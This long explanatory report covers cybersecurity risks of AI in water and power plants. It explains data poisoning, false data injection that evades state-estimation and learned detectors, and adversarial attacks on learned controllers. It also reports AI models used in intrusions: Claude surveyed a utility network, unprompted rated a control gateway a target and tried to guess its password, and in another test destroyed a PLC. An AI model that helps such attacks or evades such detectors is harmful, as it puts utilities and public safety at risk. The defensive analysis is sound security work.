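Those acceptance rates suggest that operators did not approve everything automatically, although some may have ignored the advice because they were busy. The rates don't show that operators would catch malicious advice. A recommendation of 0.1 milligrams per litre would look absurd, but 1.4 might look like an ordinary saving. The security of the advisory design also depends on where operators read the recommendation. If they open the vendor's website on the same workstation that runs SCADA, a compromised website could give an attacker a way into the plant, even with a data diode on the outgoing link.

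The write-access design saves the operator's time and can respond at night, when a small works may have nobody on site. It is unclear whether it also saves more energy. Veolia's current page claims up to 30 percent less energy for aeration, while its 2021 brochure claimed up to 25 percent. Both figures are a vendor's best results, so they can't be compared fairly with Jacobs' estimate for one plant.

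A buyer also has to find out which design a product uses. Veolia's brochure *Hubgrade Performance* (2021) describes communication from plant to cloud as "strictly one-way", but also describes a cloud service that provides optimised setpoints to the PLC control. The two claims may be compatible if "one-way" refers to which side starts the connection. Krüger's guide describes a DMZ that allows only outbound connections, to the cloud on one side and to the plant's data server on the other. This keeps outsiders from connecting to the plant, but setpoints from the cloud still reach the PLC.

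A plant that runs the model on site doesn't have to choose between sending setpoints through the cloud and typing them in. The Eastern Municipal Water District in California runs AI for aeration on an industrial controller within its existing plant network, according to Rockwell Automation, which makes the controller. The company claims the AI reduced airflow by as much as 31 percent, saves more than $100,000 a year and works without staff intervening. The utility doesn't have to trust a cloud service to send each setpoint, but it still has to trust the model and anyone who can reprogram it. Rockwell says the application was "remotely programmed", so even a local model can come with a remote connection.

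### The vendor's own access

Vendors need to fix faults and retrain models, and many do this remotely. To use this route, an attacker would first need access to a vendor employee's account or computer. At a plant with a flat network, where every device can reach every other, the attacker could then reach far more than the AI. NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects to service one piece of equipment and can then reach everything else on the network.

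Segmentation limits the damage by dividing the plant's network into zones and allowing only the traffic each zone needs, so an account for maintaining the aeration model can't reach the chlorine pumps. With brokered access, the vendor logs in to a well-protected machine in the DMZ, called a jump host, which verifies the user with a second factor such as a security key and relays the session to one device. The plant can record the session and open the connection only for an agreed maintenance period. One broker can serve every vendor and is easier to secure than a separate remote-access product for each, but it also becomes an obvious target and needs prompt updates.

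No single plant's defences can remove the risk of many plants sharing a vendor. Veolia lists more than 640 connected sites in over 30 countries, though only some of them receive setpoints. A vendor of that size can afford security staff that a town of 1,700 people can't, so a shared service may be harder to break into than the equipment it connects to. But a successful attack on it could affect many utilities at once, including some with no security failings of their own. Each plant should therefore be able to cut off its vendor without the vendor's help.

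### Training data, model files and updates

Unlike ordinary control software, a learned model depends on its training data as well as its code, so an attacker could change its behaviour by changing that data. This is called data poisoning. The attacker would need to alter the historian (the database of past plant readings), the vendor's copy of those records or the labels that engineers add to them. Even after the utility removed the intruder, the effects could last until somebody retrained the model on clean data.

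An average accuracy score can miss corrupted training data. Suppose 5 percent of the training records for a chemical dose are too high by 2 milligrams per litre. If the errors are spread evenly, a simple regression will recommend about 5 percent of 2, or 0.1 milligrams per litre, too much. But if all the wrong records come from storms, a model that distinguishes storms from dry weather could recommend nearly 2 milligrams per litre too much in every storm and be correct the rest of the time. Its average error over the year would still be about 0.1. If engineers tested the model on records from the same corrupted historian, they would see no error.

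No attacker is necessary for this to happen, since a probe that clogs in muddy water would corrupt the same records. In both cases, the defence is to keep a protected copy of the training data, compare it with laboratory samples and test the model separately in each kind of weather. Frequent retraining has costs and benefits. It removes old errors sooner, but it also gives bad data a quicker way into the controller. (An attacker can also falsify live measurements and leave the model alone, which is a separate problem.)

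A finished model is a file that the vendor usually delivers as a software update. An attacker who got into the vendor's development systems could alter that file for every customer. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) notes that attackers have already compromised trusted vendors' updates for ordinary software. Some model formats can also contain code that runs when a computer loads the file. A digital signature lets the plant check that nobody altered the file after the vendor signed it, but it doesn't help if the attacker altered the file before then.

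A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product. When researchers discover a flaw in a component, an owner with an SBOM can check which products contain it instead of waiting for each vendor to tell them. CISA's joint guidance advises owners to request one for products with built-in AI, and to ask where the vendor hosts the model. But an engineer can't learn from an SBOM how a model behaves in a storm, or read a neural network's thousands of learned numbers like a PLC program. Owners therefore need to test each new version away from the live plant and keep the old one so they can go back to it.

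Utilities have a practical reason to accept remote updates. *A cloud-based infrastructure to deploy supervisory forecast models for predictive coagulant dosing* describes a treatment plant whose PLC-based dosing program needed regular upgrades. During each upgrade, the plant fell back on a cruder dose based only on flow. Adding the forecasting part through the cloud reduced maintenance downtime. But remote updates also allow the dosing advice to change without anyone visiting the plant, so the utility should approve each new version before it takes effect.

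There is much less evidence of attacks on training data and model files than of attacks on remote access. CISA and its partners list data poisoning among the threats that owners should plan for, but don't describe a case at a utility. Poisoning would also take more work than using an unprotected modem. Most utilities should therefore fix their remote connections before working on defences against poisoning.

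### Switching the AI off

An owner who suspects any of these attacks needs to be able to disconnect the AI and keep the plant running. This is harder when a supplier has built the AI into a control device, because some of those devices need an internet connection to work. Before buying such a device, owners should ask whether it can run on site without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and the contract should say when the operator may disable its AI features.

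The sewage works has to keep its ordinary oxygen controller installed so that it can take over when the AI is switched off. Switching off the AI should return the controller to a setpoint that engineers have already chosen. Otherwise the plant may hold the last value the AI sent. NCSC recommends a tested isolation plan, with options that depend on the network. A plant with a flat network may have to cut every outside connection. A segmented plant can cut off one vendor, and a plant with a data diode may be able to keep sending readings out while it blocks everything else.

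### What the April 2026 guide on zero trust adds

Zero trust is a security approach in which no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. Each request must be justified by who is making it and what they need, and defenders assume an attacker is already inside. CISA published its zero trust guide for OT on 29 April 2026 with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. The guide covers control systems in general, but much of its advice applies directly to a connected AI service.

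The most useful addition for AI is setting permissions for individual data points inside a PLC. The guide describes rules that let a user or program read one value and write another, so a plant could let the aeration optimiser change only the oxygen setpoint. CISA also treats segmentation as a policy that owners must keep enforcing, because people misconfigure networks and add exceptions over time. One such exception, a vendor's temporary connection for installing a model, is easy to forget.

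The guide also explains why companies can't simply copy zero trust from their offices to their control systems. An ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline, and a login check that locks out an operator during an emergency could be dangerous. CISA therefore recommends passive monitoring for old equipment and calls emergency access "non-negotiable", with close auditing of the accounts that provide it. In many control networks, it prefers signing messages to encrypting them. A signature shows who sent a command and whether anyone changed it, and the equipment can still read a signed message if a certificate expires.

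Incident plans should also depend on what the attacker has reached. If an intruder is in the safety network, the guide suggests shutting down may be the right choice, since losing money is better than risking an accident. If the intruder is on a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may be able to keep running. A compromised AI service would fall between the two. The plant could probably ignore a service that only gives advice and keep running, but it would need to check its recent setpoints if the service had write access.

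### How much of the extra risk comes from AI?

In many installations, AI enlarges the attack surface, the set of places an attacker can try to get in, but often for reasons unrelated to AI. A cloud dashboard with no AI would also send plant data out and gather it in one place. Remote support for an ordinary pump controller also needs vendor accounts, and a conventional optimiser in the cloud needs the same write access as a learned one. The July 2026 attacks in Minnesota needed only internet-connected controllers.

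AI makes a control system depend on training data and on model files that engineers can't fully inspect. Language models add the risk of prompt injection, in which text planted in something the model reads acts as an instruction. AI can also increase the number of ordinary connections, because vendors want more data, more frequent updates and continuous access. A model that runs on site with no remote support adds few network routes, while a cloud service with write access adds several. A utility could even shrink its attack surface if it replaces several old vendor connections with one well-managed broker when it installs AI.

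### What a small utility can afford

Many small utilities can't fully implement these defences. CISA says that tools for discovering every device on a control network, and a separate system for testing updates, may cost too much. A data diode or jump host needs someone to install and maintain it. CISA offers a free monitoring tool, Malcolm, which can interpret common industrial protocols, but someone still has to read its alerts and know which ones matter.

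The NCSC principles are goals rather than minimum requirements. The NCSC suggests that organisations with limited resources set priorities by how important a system is, what backups it has, how long a fix would take and whether attackers are active. On that basis, a small water system should deal with exposed modems and default passwords before poisoned training data. If it then wants AI, the advisory design is more affordable, because the operator's existing control screen stays separate and nobody has to secure a command link. Carrying data out on a USB stick may look cheaper still, but a stick that returns from an infected computer can bring malware into the plant.

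Several other protections cost little. A utility can refuse write access in the contract, send only the readings the model needs, set limits in the PLC during a planned maintenance visit and practise running without the vendor. State agencies or larger neighbours could share the cost of a broker or a security specialist. Not buying the AI may be the cheapest option. CISA and its partners advise owners to check first whether an established technology meets the need. For aeration, an ordinary feedback controller may be enough.

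## Can false sensor readings mislead an AI controller or its alarms?

An attacker who can't send commands to a pump may still be able to change the readings its controller acts on, which is called false data injection. If a chlorine reading is falsely low, an AI dosing system will overdose the water, just as an ordinary PLC would. Strict rules about who may send commands don't prevent this, because the harmful command comes from the legitimate controller.

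Utilities already compare readings with each other, mainly to catch broken meters. Power grids have the best-studied version of this check, and researchers have worked out exactly which false readings it misses.

### The error check in a power grid

A grid operator can't directly measure everything it needs to know, and its meters are never perfectly accurate. It therefore uses state estimation, a calculation that infers the condition of the whole grid from many imperfect readings. The simplified, linear version is

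*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the state (the quantities the operator wants to know), and *e* is the list of meter errors. The matrix *H*, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, gives the reading each meter should show for any state. A computer finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residuals, the differences between the actual readings and those the estimate implies, and raises an alarm if their combined size, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, exceeds a threshold.

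Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same power flow, and both correctly read 100 megawatts. If an attacker raises one reading by 5 megawatts, the best estimate is the average, 102.5, and each reading differs from it by 2.5. If the attacker raises both readings by 5, the estimate is 105 and these differences, called residuals, are zero. The check then finds no error, although the estimate is twice as far from the true flow.

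The same trick works on a grid of any size, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Let *a* be the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*, the false readings are what the meters would show if the state had really shifted by *c*. The best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the residuals become

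(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is what they were before the attack. In the two-meter example, *H* is a column of two ones, so raising both readings by 5 fits the pattern with *c* = 5, while raising only one doesn't fit it for any *c*. The attacker can make *c* as large as they like without changing the residuals.

In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated the attack on standard test grids. They could introduce some undetected error by changing only 4 meters, even in a grid with 1,122, because each part of a grid directly affects only the meters near it. Putting a chosen error into one chosen quantity typically required changing about 10 meters.

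The most direct defence is to protect some of the meters. In the example, a third, protected meter would still read 100 while the other two read 105. The estimate would be 103.3, and residuals of 1.7, 1.7 and −3.3 would reveal the conflict. But a common next step is to discard the reading with the largest residual, which here is the correct one, so the software needs a record of which meter is protected. Protecting a few meters makes the attack harder, but to rule it out, operators must protect at least as many meters as there are unknown quantities in the state. In the grid with 1,122 meters, that would be at least 300.

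### What the attacker has to know and reach

Liu and colleagues point out two obstacles. An attacker must know *H*, which changes whenever staff take a line out for maintenance or equipment fails, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also change the right meters, many of which are inside guarded substations. An attacker who could reach only a random selection would need roughly 30 to 70 percent of the meters for a reasonable chance of success. The simulations also used a linear approximation that is less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong.

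Machine learning makes the first obstacle smaller. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from past measurements how power flows and voltages move together, and generates false readings only for the meters that the attacker controls. The researchers tested it in simulation against the conventional check and ten learned detectors. Its score for combining stealth with impact averaged 18.7 percent, against 5.6 percent for the best rival attack. The score is for comparing attacks and doesn't measure the chance of deceiving a real control room. The attacker still needs the past measurements and some way to change live ones.

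An attacker who breaks into a SCADA server or a historian could get both there without visiting a substation. The attackers described in the FBI's 2026 advisory had enough access to manipulate the data on operators' screens. False values on a server don't affect a PLC that reads its own probe over a wire, so an ordinary chlorine controller would keep dosing correctly. An AI optimiser that takes its data from the historian, however, would get the false values.

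### Alarms that learn what normal looks like

Engineers train a learned anomaly detector on readings from normal operation, so it needs no equation like *z* = *Hx* + *e*. It raises an alarm when new readings don't fit the patterns in that data. One common type, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error is a warning sign.

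Researchers often test these detectors on data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore. The plant has six treatment stages, 25 sensors, and 26 pumps, valves and other actuators, according to *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025). The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days that include attacks. *SRLR* (2025) reports that about 12 percent of the test records were made during attacks, a far higher share than a utility should expect.

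The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common attacks are. A detector might flag 68 percent of attack readings and 1 percent of normal ones. If 12 percent of all readings come from attacks, about nine in ten flagged readings are real attacks. If attacks take up one hour a year, fewer than one in a hundred are. Detectors also vary widely in accuracy. *SRLR* reports that, in tests on the control of a power grid's frequency, one neural network caught 99 percent of attacked points with hardly any false alarms, while another caught 67 percent and more than three-quarters of its alarms were false.

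The figures of 68 percent and 1 percent come from a real detector, an autoencoder that Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. They used data from WADI, a scaled-down water distribution network on the same Singapore campus. WADI takes readings every second, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent adds up to about 14 minutes of false alarms a day. The researchers altered some of the 82 sensor readings to hide attacks already under way.

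| What the attacker can do | Attack readings the detector still flags |
|---|---|
| Make no attempt to hide | 68% |
| Change 4 sensors, with full knowledge of the detector | 12% |
| Change one PLC's sensors, without knowing the detector's design | 36% |
| The same, but seeing only that PLC's readings | 45% |
| Replay old readings from one PLC's sensors | 64% |
| Replay old readings from every sensor | 7% |

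A fully informed attacker knows the detector's thresholds and can test false readings on a copy before sending them. A less informed attacker, who knows only that the detector uses deep learning, trains a separate network to make suspicious readings look normal. Sixteen hours of recorded normal data were enough to cut detection to 24 percent, provided the attacker could change every sensor's readings.

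A replay attack needs no such skill, but it usually needs control of nearly all the plant's sensors. In a simulated water network with 43 sensors, replaying old readings fooled the detector only when the attacker controlled at least 40 of them. With fewer, detection improved because the replayed readings, such as last week's tank level, didn't match live ones, such as the current pump pressure.

Erba and colleagues also tested their attacks live on the WADI equipment. The detector flagged four of five manipulations when they were unconcealed, but none when the researchers hid them with false readings. The researchers could alter all the sensors the detector used, which would be hard for a real intruder. The detector also raised two false alarms of ten minutes each during seven hours without attacks.

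If each sensor signed its readings, the detector could reject any that an attacker had changed in transit. But many old field devices can't sign readings, and signing doesn't help if the attacker changes the readings on the detector's computer after the signatures have been checked. Retraining the detector isn't a complete solution either. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found that detectors that scored well on clean SWaT data didn't necessarily keep those scores when the training data were contaminated.

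### Checks against physical law

Some relationships between sensor readings hold regardless of what a model has learned. If 60 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres, and 40 flow out, the level must rise by 0.4 metres an hour. If the level reading stays flat, at least one of the three sensors is faulty or its reading has been falsified. Software can check this with simple arithmetic, and an engineer can read the rule.

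*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) measures how many attacks such rules catch on SWaT. The researchers counted an attack as covered if more than 1 percent of its records broke at least one rule. With five rules, the covered attacks made up only about 10 percent of the attack records. With nine rules, the checks covered 20 of the 35 attacks and missed the other 15. The covered attacks made up 82 percent of the attack records, and only 0.36 percent of normal records broke a rule. But the researchers loosened the criteria for accepting rules after the first set missed a particular attack, so the larger set may do less well on new attacks.

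Physical checks make a small falsification harder, because a false tank level must agree with two flow meters. An attacker who controls all three sensors can still choose values that balance, just as raising both power meters by 5 produced no residual. A full replay of recorded readings also passes, because readings from a real plant are physically consistent.

### Test signals for replays, and separate sensors for better forgeries

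To catch a replay, the controller can add small random changes to its commands and look for their effects in the readings. Engineers call this watermarking. On the chlorine line, the controller might vary the pump's speed by 1 percent in a secret, random pattern. The true chlorine level would follow that pattern faintly after a delay, whereas a recording from last week would contain the effects of last week's pattern.

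The software predicts each reading from the command it sent, including the watermark, and measures the gap between the predicted and actual readings. For a single sensor, it can square the gap and divide by the gap's normal variance. If the readings are genuine and the noise follows a bell curve, the result exceeds 6.6 about 1 percent of the time. During a replay, it exceeds 6.6 more often. A stronger watermark makes this difference clearer but also disturbs the process more.

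*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off with reinforcement learning, keeping the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthening it when the readings look suspicious. It detected replays quickly, with less disturbance than a fixed watermark. The tests used an emulator of a machine-tool controller, a textbook mass-and-spring model and a small electric motor, all of which respond much faster than a water main. On a chlorine line, where a change may take many minutes to reach the probe, detection would probably take longer.

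*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) proposes a related defence for virtual power plants, which are large groups of small batteries and solar installations that an operator controls together. The defence makes small changes to the setpoints of some of these devices and checks whether the response shows up in the measurements. A penalty in the learning software's reward discourages changes that would disturb the grid's voltage.

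Watermarking is much weaker against an attacker who has a good model of the process and can alter both commands and readings. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates such an attack on a plant that adds fluoride to water. The attacker learns from data how the process responds to the dosing pump, raises the controller's dosing command, and subtracts the expected effect from the reading. If the true level rises from 0.7 to 1.2 milligrams per litre, the attacker subtracts 0.5 and the screen still shows 0.7. The rest of the signal is genuine, so it would still contain any watermark.

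The attacker's model is never perfect, and the researchers compared two detectors that look for traces of its errors. CUSUM is a long-established method that adds up small deviations until they cross a limit. Its performance depended heavily on its settings, and it did worse against gradual attacks. PASAD learns a signal's normal pattern from its history. It was more reliable when the attacker's model was wrong or the sensors were noisy.

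An independent measurement is a simpler defence against this attack. A second fluoride probe with its own wiring and display, or a sample that an operator tests by hand, would show 1.2 whatever the attacker did to the network. Like a safety instrumented system, the second probe has to be separate, because one intrusion can change the readings from two probes that report through the same PLC. A daily hand test is cheap but might find an overdose only after many people have drunk the water.

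### False readings fed to a learned controller

When a sensor is wrong, an ordinary feedback controller makes a predictable mistake. If a chlorine probe reads 0.1 milligrams per litre too low, for example, the controller keeps the chlorine level 0.1 milligrams per litre too high. A neural network's mistakes are harder to predict, because a small change in several readings may barely affect its output or may change it completely. An attacker who has a copy of the network can search for the changes that do the most harm.

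Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested false voltage readings against a reinforcement-learning controller for a simulated local grid with 123 junctions. The controller adjusts transformers, batteries and solar equipment once an hour to keep every voltage within 5 percent of its nominal value. Over 50 simulated days, it allowed 650 voltage violations with unaltered readings and 5,437 when the attacker could shift each reading by up to 10 percent of nominal. The attacker calculated these shifts in 20 small steps to steer the controller towards the actions that the controller rated worst. Random errors would be less damaging.

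Nothing in the test screened the readings before they reached the controller, and the attacker knew the network's internal numbers exactly. Errors of 10 percent are also large when the permitted band is 5 percent either way. The researchers didn't give the same false readings to a conventional controller, so the results don't show that learned control is more vulnerable than the equipment it would replace.

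The proposed defence is adversarial training, in which the controller trains in simulation on readings falsified by the attack and learns actions that still work reasonably well. After this training, the controller allowed no violations under either the strong attack or a simpler one that calculated its errors in a single step. A controller trained only on the simpler attack still allowed 257 violations under the strong one. The defence therefore depends on the designers anticipating an attack at least as strong as the one the controller later faces.

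Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers that had learned to do a task within safety limits. The attacker had no access to the controller's internals, but used 20 recordings of safe operation and a simulator of the task to build its own models of the controller and of what counted as unsafe. On a simulated car that had to stay inside a boundary, the attack raised the number of unsafe steps from about 1 to 97 in a run of 300. Adversarial training reduced that only to between 65 and 72, and it made the results worse on a drone task.

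A different kind of training, which penalises the controller for changing its action much when its readings change slightly, worked better. The best version cut the unsafe steps on the car task from 97 to fewer than 1. But on the drone task, this kind of training roughly halved the controller's score in normal operation. A utility might similarly end up with an optimiser that is hard to mislead with false readings but saves much less energy.

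In a driving simulator, false sensor readings made an AI-controlled car break its speed limit about 12 times per run, which it almost never did without the attack. The attack lowered the car's overall task score by only about 4 percent. A utility that judged its AI by energy savings could miss a similar problem. It would need to monitor safety measurements separately, using sensors independent of the AI's data feed.

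The researchers also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by altering the data inside its vision software. They didn't try to fool the camera itself. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs with the attack and in none of 20 runs without it.

These robot results may not carry over to utilities. A robot can leave its track within seconds, while a water tank takes hours to empty, which gives staff and simple limit switches time to act. The attacker in the robot tests could also change every input at every step and had a suitable simulator to practise on. Building an accurate simulator of a particular waterworks would be much harder. But a utility's historian contains recordings of safe operation, so a stolen copy would give an attacker a useful start.

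A controller might also detect unfamiliar readings and hand over to a simpler system. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trained several networks to predict how well each action would turn out on a simulated local grid. When their predictions differ widely, a conservative optimiser takes over. Falsified readings generally increased these differences, most clearly when the attacker knew the network and less consistently when the attacker could only query it.

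In a wider test of unusual conditions, such as surges in demand and sudden losses of solar power, the handover removed 94 percent of the extra constraint violations in the most serious cases. This required replacing the learned controller in 76 percent of the test runs. These figures don't measure protection against attacks. The conservative optimiser also relies on data about the state of the grid, so if that data comes from the same false meters, it can lead to the same error.

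## Have attackers used AI against water and power systems?

At least one attacker has used AI against a water utility. In January 2026, an attacker inside a Mexican water utility's office network used commercial language models, which found a possible way into the utility's control systems, but the attempt to get in failed. Attackers can use AI as a tool even against plants that run no AI themselves. If a plant does run AI, false sensor readings can mislead it.

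Other attacks in 2026 did disrupt plants. They included attacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states, and one that shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody had publicly attributed any of these to AI by 13 October, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

Much of the evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from companies that sell security, including Dragos, Frenos, Forescout and Booz Allen Hamilton. They have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, though some of their findings suggest it is still limited.

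### The failed attempt near Monterrey

The utility provides water and drainage in the Monterrey area. It was one of several Mexican public bodies that an unknown attacker broke into between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help with the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

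The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools. The attacker then used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and organise the results in Spanish.

After getting into the office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control systems and office computers and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Although the attacker hadn't asked it to look for control systems and showed no real knowledge of them, Claude identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and tried to guess its password. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had got into the control systems.

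It is unclear whether a successful guess would have let the attacker command equipment through the gateway or only view it. The attacker may have had no interest in pumps, since the wider campaign stole government data and civilian records.

Dragos says the AI identified the gateway within hours of the attacker entering the office network, and that this usually takes considerably longer by hand. It gives no measurements to support the comparison, and a person who noticed the gateway could have looked up the product. The time saved on programming is easier to see. Claude wrote a 17,000-line toolkit based on publicly known techniques and kept repairing it as parts failed. It also turned a basic program for controlling hacked computers into a professional-quality one within two days.

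Dragos sells monitoring, and it concludes that utilities need monitoring and detection as well as firewalls and good passwords. But it also says that current models don't give attackers any new capabilities specific to control systems, and that it hasn't seen real attackers use AI to disrupt plants autonomously. Those statements weaken its sales case, so its account is probably not just meant to frighten customers. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, similarly concludes in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that AI lets more people target control systems, but so far with existing techniques.

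### What the US agencies reported about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies published advisory AA26-231A, which warns of an active threat to Siemens S7 PLCs. Press accounts of it differed. Smart Industry's headline, *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, suggests that criminals had beaten the devices' security, while SC Media wrote that "unspecified" attackers were mounting AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure.

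The text of the advisory settles most of these differences. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the EPA state as fact that attackers are using AI to write scripts for exploiting these controllers, and that the attackers disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have intelligence that they can't publish, but outsiders can't check the claim.

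The agencies say the attackers are reading and writing data in controllers, "potentially" to gather information, test their tools or prepare a later attack. They think the attackers are probably still doing reconnaissance and developing their tools. The agencies say disrupted processes, broken equipment and safety incidents "could" happen, but they don't report any damage, name a victim or say whether the activity changed how a plant ran.

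The agencies also don't say who the attackers are, as Greig (2026) points out in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, so "cybercriminals" is a guess. Iran is a more plausible candidate, because US agencies had warned in July that Iran-affiliated groups were targeting several makes of PLC, including Siemens. The August advisory doesn't make that connection, however. Sabin (2026) presents the scripts in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* as part of the same wave as the attacks on US water systems. Both involve PLCs, but the attackers in Minnesota targeted two Rockwell models.

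The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such scripts, but they give no measurements. The scripts use free, publicly available software for communicating with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer could have written similar ones without AI. The attackers look for poorly protected devices that are reachable from the internet, as earlier attackers did.

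The list of targets includes some Siemens safety controllers, so an attacker might be able to tamper with a plant's shutdown logic as well.

### Can AI models plan an attack?

Frenos, a company that tests the security of control systems, published a study in October 2026 of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on such systems. The total of 16,980 tests overstates the study's scale, because most required a single decision. Only 2,520 required a complete attack plan, and another 576 were simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

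| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best non-US open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

(Frontier models are the most advanced ones, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it.)

The researchers counted a model as successful if its plan would work in a simulation, which is a narrower test than carrying out an attack. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, they told each model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the possible actions and the goal. The model then had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal. For the Monterrey gateway, the equivalent would be telling the model that the attacker already had the password and asking what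 to do next, but the real attack failed at getting the password.

Frenos itself says the study doesn't show that AI can find a target or carry out an attack without human direction. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

The percentages are success rates across individual attempts. Frenos also reports coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once. A model that solved each of ten attack paths once in ten tries would have 100 percent coverage but succeed in only 10 percent of its attempts. Coverage may matter more if an attacker can test plans in a simulator and discard the bad ones. It matters less if the attacker can test them only on a live plant, where a failed attempt could set off an alarm or break something.

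The wide range of scores is hard to interpret because Frenos didn't name the models. A low score could mean that a model lacked the skill or refused to help. The scores could also understate what the models can do. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas says the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software might have improved the results (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*).

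### Can they carry one out?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no security products to sell, tests advanced AI models. One of its tests, Cooling Tower, is a simulated network that includes industrial control systems. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck in the IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack control systems.

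*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May, reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. But the model started with access to a small, undefended network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says the results don't show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems.

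Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in its Virginia laboratory, which imitates a factory and has hundreds of devices, including PLCs, a SCADA platform and a robotic arm. The company gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents, and they achieved all eight goals it had set. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the network's outer defences. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

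The models needed a person's approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), which describes the findings as preliminary. They achieved all eight goals, but not every attempt worked. Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on computers slowed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting that allowed only local control prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around such obstacles by trying another route.

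In one result especially relevant to utilities, a model found that a single SCADA gateway had open, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. An attacker who controlled that gateway could have commanded the PLCs and falsified what operators saw on their screens at the same time. The weakness was in the network's design, and a human intruder could have used it too.

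Forescout tried something harder and had much less success. Its researchers had an attack that used a known flaw to run their own code on one model of PLC, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. This eventually worked, but a researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends and help it analyse the device's software. The final stage of getting the code to run took eight and a half hours over several days and cost $535.74 in Claude usage fees.

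Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that the test showed Claude could help hackers target PLCs in water utilities and other industries. But Claude needed so much expert help that the test mainly shows it could help hackers who are already experts. Newer models may need less help, since the final stage used Claude Opus 4.6, which did worse than Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack on an office network.

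The researchers then asked Claude to turn the attack into lasting remote control of the PLC, and one of its attempts permanently destroyed the device. An attacker who made the same mistake at a pumping station would fail to take control of the pump, but the utility would still lose its controller.

Booz Allen's models had an easier task than Forescout's researchers, who were trying to make a PLC run code its manufacturer never intended it to run. The models mostly used default passwords and commands the equipment normally accepts.

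### Does AI replace expertise, or just speed up familiar attacks?

One view is that AI removes the need for specialist knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a shortage of this knowledge has limited attacks on industrial plants. It says the developers of the ZionSiphon malware couldn't identify the right equipment themselves, whereas Claude did so for the attacker in Mexico. Several security specialists took a different view, telling Sabin in August that AI reduces the time and expertise hackers need but doesn't fundamentally change how they get in.

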